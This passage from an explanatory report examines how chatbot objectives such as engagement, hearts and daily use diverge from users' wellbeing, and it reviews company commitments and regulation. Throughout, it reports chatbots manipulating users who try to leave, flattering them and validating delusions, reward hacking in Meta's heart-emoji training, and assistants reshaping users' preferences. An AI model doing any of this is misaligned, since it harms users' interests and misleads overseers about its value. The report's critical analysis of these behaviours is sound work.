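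They also prove a general theorem. It assumes that total value rises with every attribute, that resources are limited so attributes eventually trade off against one another, and that a fixed objective rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. The optimiser must also keep going until it has pushed the objective as high as possible. The main condition is then that

$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\,\}\ \text{ is compact for every } u$$

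Here $s$ lists the amounts of all the attributes, $C(s)\le 0$ means that resources allow $s$, $U(s)$ is its total value, and $u$ is any level of value. "Compact" means, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. This condition fails if, for example, enough entertainment could make up for any loss of sleep. Diminishing returns to every attribute make the condition more likely to hold. Finally, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. When all these conditions hold, optimisation eventually drives total value down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is.

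The proof starts with a state that has the highest objective among all possible states worth at least $u$. Compactness guarantees that one exists. The optimiser can then take a little more from an attribute the objective ignores and spend the resources on one it counts. This raises the objective, so its maximum must be at a state worth less than $u$.

In the table, the damage is limited because diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero. Real systems aren't optimised without limit either, and users who are miserable enough may leave, which would lower revenue. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how soon a particular chatbot will make people worse off. In practice, it means that early success doesn't show that an objective will remain safe. The attribute it ignores could be a user's sleep, or the feelings of a friend who isn't in the conversation.

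### People in conflict with themselves

So far we have assumed that each person has one consistent set of wishes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

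Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item in a feed, the impulsive self goes on to the next with probability $p$, whatever the reflective self thinks. The reflective self gets an average value of $v$ from each item while it is interested, and has a probability $q$ of staying interested after each one. Every item also costs it $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The expected value of a visit, $S$, and the expected number of items, $T$, are

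$$S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}\qquad\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second covers the part after it has had enough, when impulse alone keeps the user watching. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. With $v=2$ and $W=1$, different feeds give these results:

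| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Videos watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 14 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The more interesting feed and the more tempting one both lengthen visits from 10 videos to 14, but the more interesting feed raises the user's value by 4, while the more tempting one lowers it by 4. Even a company that wants its users to be happy can't tell the two apart by session length alone. If the company keeps making the feed more tempting, viewing rises to 20 videos, at which point the user's value is zero. Any further increase in temptation makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation changes, maximum engagement always leaves the user with no value. This could explain why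 some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

A more tempting video may also be a better one. Suppose each rise of 0.1 in $p$ also adds 0.04 to the average value of a video. The user then does best at $p=0.5$, watching 11 videos for a value of 11. Engagement peaks at about $p=0.93$, where the user watches almost 24 videos for a value of zero.

In this model the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than minutes spent. But returning shows only that the user expects some benefit, which could be 1 or 14. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how long they will stay. Someone who always expects to watch for ten minutes and stays for two hours could keep coming back to a feed that makes them worse off.

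Chatbot users have to write something to continue, which may give the reflective self more chances to leave. But when users said goodbye, companion apps' attempts to keep them talking drew extra messages even from people who kept repeating that they had to go. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones. That is reasonable for someone who regrets a lost evening, but people can also be too strict about harmless fun when they reflect.

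### Preferences that the system changes

A chatbot may also change what its user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Eventually, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self.

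Carroll and colleagues make the reward depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, as well as on what happens. A developer can then use the person's state of mind at each moment, at the start or at the end. Slightly simplified, the three objectives are

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)\qquad U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t)$$

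Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does, and $H$ is the number of steps. In one example, a feed can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now rates this at −100 a time. Once he has seen one he becomes a believer, and rates it at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories three times gives these totals:

| Whose judgement counts | Total for three showings | What the system does |
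|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Converts him |
| Bob at the start | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob at the end | +300 | Converts him |

A recommender that adds up clicks has an objective similar to the one based on Bob's preferences at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary preference training to the objective based on his preferences at the end, because raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Surveys that ask about regret weeks later have the same weakness, since a user won over by a chatbot may have no regrets.

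Relying on the earlier self protects Bob, but only because he starts out as a sceptic. If he were already a believer, the system would keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. The earlier self can also misjudge what the later self could bear. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

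The numbers can't show which self should count. If the feed offered Bob opera, and he was bored at first but later loved it, every number could stay the same, but most people would approve of the influence. Teachers and therapists also change what people want, often because those people ask them to. Choosing between Bob's two selves therefore requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate.

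No optimisation period is completely safe. Optimising over a short period gives the system less time to manipulate users gradually and less reward for doing so, but it misses delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait can cause. Optimising over a long period captures those harms but gives the system more time to change the user.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find fault with all of them. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing. Their examples are tiny and have known preferences, so they show that an objective can go wrong but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first agreeing on a theory.

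### Whether a signal measures value

Whoever chooses a notion of value still has to connect it to data. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden variable that causes people's behaviour, much as psychologists treat intelligence as a hidden cause of test scores. They worked with tweet notifications that Twitter sent to millions of people.

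Their method needs one signal whose meaning the designer trusts, which they call an anchor. They chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value. In symbols,

$$P(V=1\mid A=1)=0$$

where $V=1$ means that the user values the notification and $A=1$ means that the user clicked the button. They then used three days of data to estimate $P(V=1\mid \text{all behaviours})$, the probability that someone values a notification given everything they did with it. A feed could rank by this probability instead of a hand-chosen weighted sum.

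The estimate requires three assumptions. Clicking the button must carry information about value whatever else the user did. Clicking must not cause any of the other behaviours. Once a user has clicked, how they reached the notification must not change what the click means.

The first version of the model treated behaviours as unrelated to one another once value was known, and most of its probabilities came out below zero. Another version included the necessary order of events, such as opening a tweet before replying to it, but it implied that opening a tweet was a sign of low value. Milli, Belli and Hardt realised that people often open a tweet to find out what it is before clicking "See less often". When they added this link, the probabilities became plausible:

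| Behaviour | Probability that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 65% |
| Watching a video | 77% |
| Following a link | 84% |
| Replying | 93% |

In the model, time spent in the app also meant different things in different situations. A long visit raised the probability to 91% when the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only to 64% when the user was already in the app.

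However, "value" here comes close to meaning that the user wouldn't have clicked "See less often". People who reply in anger may never click it, so the 93% for replies could include many quarrels. To estimate how the behaviours relate to value, Milli, Belli and Hardt also assumed that people valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. People who click the button may also be unusual. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, people who run recommenders reported that only 1% or 2% of users adjust a control.

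Milli, Belli and Hardt draw on the standards for educational and psychological tests for a fuller test of validity, meaning whether a measure captures what its name says. To apply those standards to hearts, Meta would check whether the available reactions can express everything it means by satisfaction, and interview users about why they give hearts. It would also check whether hearts relate to other behaviours as expected and predict answers to separate surveys, and look at what happens when it trains on hearts. Milli, Belli and Hardt carried out only one of these checks on their own measure, the one on how behaviours relate to one another.

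### Weights and minimums

Since no single measure is adequate, developers usually combine several. A weighted objective chooses the model $m$ that achieves

$$\max_m \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,s_k(m)$$

where $s_k(m)$ is the model's score on measure $k$ and $w_k$ is that measure's weight. A constrained objective maximises one score and sets a minimum, $c_k$, for each of the others:

$$\max_m\ s_1(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_k(m)\ge c_k\ \text{ for } k=2,\dots,K$$

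Suppose a company has measured three versions of a chatbot on engagement, scored from 0 to 100, and on the percentage of users' mistakes each version corrects. The last three columns give the weighted totals, with the weight on engagement listed first.

| Version | Engagement | Mistakes corrected | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50% | **78** | 70 | 62 |
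| B | 70 | 80% | 73 | **75** | 77 |
| C | 50 | 95% | 63.5 | 72.5 | **81.5** |

The company chooses a different version with each pair of weights. If it instead maximises engagement and requires the chatbot to correct at least 75% of mistakes, it chooses B. It also chooses B with equal weights, until engineers build version D, which has an engagement score of 100 and corrects 55% of mistakes. With equal weights, D scores 77.5 and replaces B because its extra engagement makes up for the mistakes it doesn't correct. With the 75% minimum, the company still chooses B, because D doesn't qualify however engaging it is.

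Meta's experiment with hearts used weighted rewards. Han and colleagues found that the heart model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. For future work, they suggest counting hearts only when a reply scores highly enough for helpfulness. They expect this to still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving, but not repeated goodbyes to someone who has just arrived.

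During training, a developer can enforce a minimum by penalising the model for falling short and raising the penalty until the model complies. Exceeding the minimum then earns no extra reward. A chatbot that corrects 75% of mistakes would score the same as one that corrects 95%, if both met the minimum and were equally engaging.

A minimum also depends on a proxy, since a chatbot could reach 75% by correcting spelling and ignoring delusions. A version can also pass by chance. If it really corrects 72% of mistakes, it has roughly a one in ten chance of reaching 75% in a test of 400 conversations. If a company tested 20 such versions, each on fresh conversations, the chance that at least one would pass is more than 80%, even though all of them should fail.

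### Measures held back and limits on optimisation

A developer can also keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks. For example, it might train a chatbot on raters' choices, then check it with a survey about regret or a set of private test conversations. If the training score rises while the other measures fall, the developer has evidence of reward hacking, as Meta did when version 12 lost on its internal traffic. The survey becomes a less reliable check if the developer also uses it to choose which version to release, because the developer is then optimising for the survey results.

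*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses ways to make gaming harder, including using diverse measures, keeping them secret, choosing among them at random, and deciding after the event which ones count. Secrecy makes a measure harder to trust, because people can't inspect it. Manheim also recommends imagining how somebody could game a measure before using it. If Meta had asked how a chatbot might earn hearts without being useful, it could have found the goodbyes in its training data before training on them.

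Another approach is to optimise less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, in a wide range of simulated tasks, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often worsened performance on the true goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other works that discuss limiting optimisation for this reason. Chatbot training already limits optimisation somewhat by penalising the model for moving away from the original, and a developer can increase this penalty or stop training early. Either choice gives up improvements when the measure is good, and a developer can't locate the critical point without independent evidence about the goal.

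Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the objective regularly can help. In their recommender example, the company could optimise revenue and quality until all four amounts reached 5, then stop or change the objective. This works if the system changes slowly compared with how often people revise the objective, and if the system doesn't waste resources. Somebody also has to notice which neglected value now matters most. Keeping the neglected values fixed would prevent the damage too, but a developer can't easily do that for a value nobody thought to list.

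### Who sets the weights, and whether to ask about values

None of these methods establishes how much engagement a corrected mistake is worth. At present, the companies' engineers and managers mostly decide that. Users could decide for themselves through settings, but most would probably never open them. Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to answer questions regularly, which would give better data on people who don't volunteer for surveys. The company would still have to decide how to combine the panel's answers.

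Minimums may be easier for outsiders to set than weights. A doctor can say how often a chatbot must recognise a medical emergency without knowing what an extra minute of use is worth to the company. When people's goals conflict, Manheim recommends structured discussion and a compromise that everyone finds acceptable, even if it isn't the best result for anyone. He thinks a measure that hides such a conflict is often worse than doing nothing.

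Some researchers propose asking people about their values instead of which reply they prefer. In 2024, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this with 500 Americans. In a chat with a language model, each participant described what they would pay attention to when advising somebody in a difficult situation, such as a young woman considering an abortion. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser for that situation. About 89% felt well represented by the process.

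When people choose between two replies to Alice, their preference might show only that they like the friendlier one. In an interview, they could explain that they want an assistant to remember what she asked for and to find out why she has changed her mind. They might also raise considerations that a company's measures leave out. An interview gives more weight to people's considered views than a click does.

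Developers could also replace a single preference score with the norms that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe for different kinds of conversation. A statement about the weather should be true, while advice to see a therapist should also suit the listener's needs and be a sensible way of meeting them. A developer could give raters separate questions for factual answers, personal advice and political debate, but would then need a way to recognise which kind of conversation it was.

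Developers still have to turn values and standards into scores before they can train on them. A grader that checks whether a reply shows "respect for Alice's earlier commitment" could reward a chatbot for merely mentioning the commitment. Interviews don't remove the problem of influence either, especially if a chatbot conducts them. They may be most useful for helping people decide what to measure and which minimums to set, while the developer continues to check what happens to users.

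## What companies say they optimise for, and what binds them

Companies publish far more about the values they want their chatbots to have than about the metrics they use to choose between versions. OpenAI is the best-documented case because journalists have learned enough about its internal targets to compare them with its public statements.

### OpenAI's public aim and its growth target

In August 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to help people use their attention well, not to hold it. It played down time spent in ChatGPT, saying that less time is often a sign of success, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and it linked return visits to revenue on the grounds that people whom ChatGPT helps are likely to subscribe.

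Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered, because OpenAI had until then judged its work by how impressive the technology was. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. That October, two months after the statement about attention, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

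The memo doesn't directly contradict the August statement, because someone who asks one question and leaves counts as a daily user, as does someone who stays for five hours. But the two still conflict when people don't need a chatbot every day. Suppose 60 people use ChatGPT daily and 40 use it two days a week, an average of 71.4 users a day. If five of the 40 start coming every day, the average rises to 75, and the company meets its 5% target. The increase is the same whether those five have found new uses for ChatGPT at work or have started turning to it whenever they feel lonely.

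OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", but it doesn't seem to have published a measure that separates healthy use from unhealthy use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction. The paper is hard to reconcile with wanting people to get back to their lives, although it doesn't establish what ChatGPT is trained to optimise for.

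### What the Model Spec covers

OpenAI makes its most specific promise about objectives in its *Model Spec* (2025). The version dated 27 October 2025 forbids the model to pursue "revenue or upsell" for the company, and neither users nor developers can override this rule. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should explain that the free plan may well be enough. The rule in that version doesn't mention time spent, but in March 2026 OpenAI described the same section as a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

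OpenAI hasn't explained how it decides which time is non-beneficial. It also notes that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, so the commitment doesn't clearly cover notifications, the measures that decide an A/B test, or a product team's growth target. This gap allowed OpenAI to release the flattering update of April 2025.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also covers how the model should use past conversations and memories when working out what somebody wants.

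*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage in which OpenAI writes that a model which optimises for "immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what they really want risks paternalism. OpenAI says the model should instead raise what a person might think on reflection, for instance that they could regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to them.

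Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A lonely user who asks for another hour of company is such a case, because being faithful to the request may not be the most caring thing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models still fall short of the Spec, and that the company is trying out different methods for teaching them the values.

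### Anthropic on engagement and reliance

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is more direct about engagement. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people, or to encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in their interest. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion.

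This standard is close to the reflective self in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model and just as hard to measure. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations feeling better off. It would be easy to ask users whether they do, but the high ratings for flattering advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that their answers would be a worse guide.

Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's main authors, write that it plays a crucial role in training and that Anthropic will be open about where Claude falls short, for example in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They also acknowledge that Claude is central to the company's commercial success. The constitution doesn't fully apply to some specialised models, and businesses that build products on Claude can change its default behaviour within limits that Anthropic sets. Anthropic doesn't appear to have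 published which usage figures its product teams follow, or how much those figures affect launch decisions. Despite Anthropic's stated intentions, its own reward model did little to steer Claude away from disempowering replies.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the companion apps

Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app state that the app should be as helpful as possible while avoiding harmful output. They don't discuss engagement. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports the app's monthly users to investors, but outsiders don't know whether Google also considers usage when it trains Gemini or chooses which versions to release. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

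Meta's researchers, by contrast, have described in detail how they trained its social characters to be engaging, but Meta doesn't seem to have published a comparable account of when engagement should give way to a user's interests. Its general assistant may have different objectives from its characters, and the experiment with heart emojis shows only what one team tried.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has published standing instructions that tell its chatbot Grok to seek the truth, but it hasn't described the rewards it uses to train Grok. In July 2025 it released Ani, an animated companion with an affection score that rises as the user talks to her and unlocks more intimate behaviour. This scoring game encourages people to keep talking, whatever reward the underlying model was trained on.

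Unusually for a companion app, Chai has published its targets, conversation length and retention. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, argued in a 2024 TED talk that companions designed to maximise engagement would be dangerous and that developers should optimise for human flourishing. Yet Replika was one of the apps that responded manipulatively to goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' test. The result shows that a founder's stated aim can reveal little about what users experience, though it doesn't prove that Replika trained on engagement.

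### How revenue changes the target

A company's business model affects which kinds of use it has reason to encourage. Suppose a chatbot's new manner leads someone to send 300 more messages a month, and each message costs the company 0.2 cents to answer. With made-up prices, the effect on its profit would be:

| Source of revenue | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly subscription | $0.00 | $0.60 | −$0.60 |
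| Usage fee of 0.3 cents a message | $0.90 | $0.60 | +$0.30 |
| One advert per ten messages, at 3 cents each | $0.90 | $0.60 | +$0.30 |

A subscription business loses money on the extra messages unless they make the customer more likely to stay. With a $20 subscription, a rise of three percentage points in the chance of renewal would cover their 60-cent cost. The business therefore gains more from attachment than from long conversations, and a chatbot can create attachment by being useful or by making people feel guilty about leaving.

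Usage fees reward volume, but the customers are mostly businesses and software developers, who see the bill and can switch to a supplier whose model gives shorter answers. Advertising also rewards volume, but users pay nothing, so they have no bill to check. Advertisers value a question about mattresses more than a conversation about grief, so a company that depends on adverts gains if its chatbot steers people towards shopping.

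High engagement doesn't guarantee revenue under any of these models. When Character.AI announced a $150 million funding round at a $1 billion valuation in March 2023, it advertised that active users spent more than two hours a day with its characters. On 12 October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and long conversations with people who mostly paid nothing were expensive to run. It is unclear how much each contributed to the bankruptcy.

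In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of the 2023 valuation. The sale still needs court approval. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. Character.AI says the service will continue and user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The buyer will be able to choose a new objective for the characters and may not feel bound by what the old management said about engagement.

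### Adverts in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI mentioned only subscriptions when it explained why its interests matched its users'. Six months later it began showing adverts. By 31 August 2026, adverts were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which lists advertising as a pillar of the business alongside subscriptions, enterprise contracts and usage fees. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 had run campaigns, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports a total reach of 89 countries, although The Information counted 83.

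These sums are still small for a product with more than a billion weekly users. The August rate comes to less than a dollar a year per user, compared with $240 from a subscriber paying $20 a month. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to earn more from the people who don't subscribe. In October it introduced a more visual format for adverts and more tools for measuring whether they work (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

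Choosing the adverts is a separate optimisation problem inside the same product. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning advert.

OpenAI published principles for its advertising business in January 2026, before the first adverts appeared. It promised not to let adverts influence ChatGPT's answers, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It also planned not to show adverts to users under 18 or near sensitive subjects such as mental health.

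Outsiders can partly test the first promise by asking the same questions from accounts with and without adverts and comparing the answers. The promise about time spent is harder to test, and OpenAI could keep both promises and still come to favour versions of ChatGPT that earn more from adverts. If two versions are equally helpful but people ask one of them more questions about products, that version will earn more, even though no advertiser has changed its answers. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI considers advertising revenue when choosing between such versions.

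Rivals have taken different positions on adverts. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of them, arguing that adverts would create an incentive to optimise for time spent and return visits when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that Perplexity, an AI search company that had tried adverts, was abandoning them because they might make users doubt its answers. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January that Google had no plans for adverts in the Gemini app, though Google shows them in its AI search results. Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose which adverts and posts they see, so it can make money from a chat that contains no adverts.

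Users can check Anthropic's no-adverts position more easily than a promise about how adverts work, because they can see whether adverts appear. But Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it still gains when people come back.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on warnings, children and suicide. Few of the main measures reach the objective itself:

| Measure | Status | Main content | Does it reach the objective? |
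|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and reminders that the companion isn't human | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, a published suicide-prevention procedure, extra protection for minors | No |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Protection against dependence, with rules for minors and emergencies | Yes, in the published draft |
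| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since 2 February 2025 | Ban on manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Only in severe cases |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened 11 September 2025 | Compulsory questions to seven companies | Asks about it, but sets no rule |
| State suits against OpenAI | Florida in June 2026, eight more states in October | Claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety | Not directly |

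An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. If a company knows a user is a minor, the final law requires it to remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. New York requires a similar reminder for users of any age, but it doesn't have to suggest a break. A company can comply with both laws while training its chatbot to maximise the number of messages between reminders.

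California's governor also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety, or optimise engagement at the expense of the bill's safeguards. He objected that such broad restrictions might amount to banning children from using these products. The bill would have regulated what companies optimise for, but they would have struggled to prove that their chatbots could never behave in these ways.

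China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. The clause on design goals addresses the objective itself, but companies are unlikely to put in writing that they aim to induce addiction. A regulator would have to infer the goal from targets such as session length, or from what the chatbot does when people say goodbye.

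The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that aim to seriously distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove what the company intended. But significant harm is difficult to prove, and a companion that keeps somebody talking for an extra 80 seconds would be unlikely to qualify. The Digital Services Act has wider duties on risky design, which the European Commission has used against TikTok's feed, but they apply only to services the Commission designates as very large platforms or search engines. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the designation threshold of 45 million. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design in consumer products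 more generally.

The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked them, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. It demanded the answers for a study, which it can do without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It doesn't seem to have published any findings yet.

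According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), state attorneys general suing OpenAI allege that it told the public ChatGPT was safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young people and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. A court could decide these claims without ruling on how OpenAI trains its models. A settlement could go further, as when Meta agreed to change Facebook and Instagram.

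### Whether an outsider could check

A company's claim that it optimises for users' benefit covers the rewards used in training, the results that decide a launch, and the targets managers set for their teams. Outsiders can observe how the chatbot behaves, but they usually can't see any of these.

Behavioural tests are cheap and need no permission. Researchers could repeat the goodbye test by De Freitas and colleagues on every new version of an app. If the share of manipulative replies rose from 5% to 10%, about 435 conversations with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI has also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. Others can use it to check how well a model follows the Spec, though so few examples can't cover everything that hundreds of millions of users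 might raise.

Such tests can show that a chatbot discourages users from leaving, but not why. A chatbot could also pass every test even if its maker chose between versions by daily use, if the most used versions were simply faster. Test accounts also have no history, and chatbots are more sycophantic when they have information about the user. Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem by asking participants to share their ChatGPT records. This gives researchers real conversations without the company's help, but only from people willing to share them.

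Outsiders could learn more with access to company data. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks in the EU. Regulators can also require these platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, which would include how they choose between versions. Most chatbots have no equivalent requirements, and researchers who work with a company, as MIT researchers did with OpenAI, depend on its goodwill.

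Records of launch decisions would be more informative than published reward weights. A weight of 0.1 on heart emojis looks harmless, and Meta discovered the goodbyes only by running a live test. If a company claimed that it never trades honesty for growth, an auditor could ask for its last 50 A/B tests and pick out the versions that brought more people back but did worse on a test of sycophancy. If there were 12 such versions and the company released ten of them, the claim would be false, whatever the company had written in its specification. The auditor would not need to see the model's parameters or training data, but the company would have to run the sycophancy test on every version.

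No law in the table requires companies to keep or disclose such records. California will require annual reports from July 2027, but these will cover suicide-prevention procedures and how often chatbots refer people to crisis services. For now, outsiders learn about internal targets mainly from employees who talk to journalists, as with the growth memo, and from documents disclosed in litigation. The suits against OpenAI could bring out more such documents if they get far enough for the states to demand its internal files.
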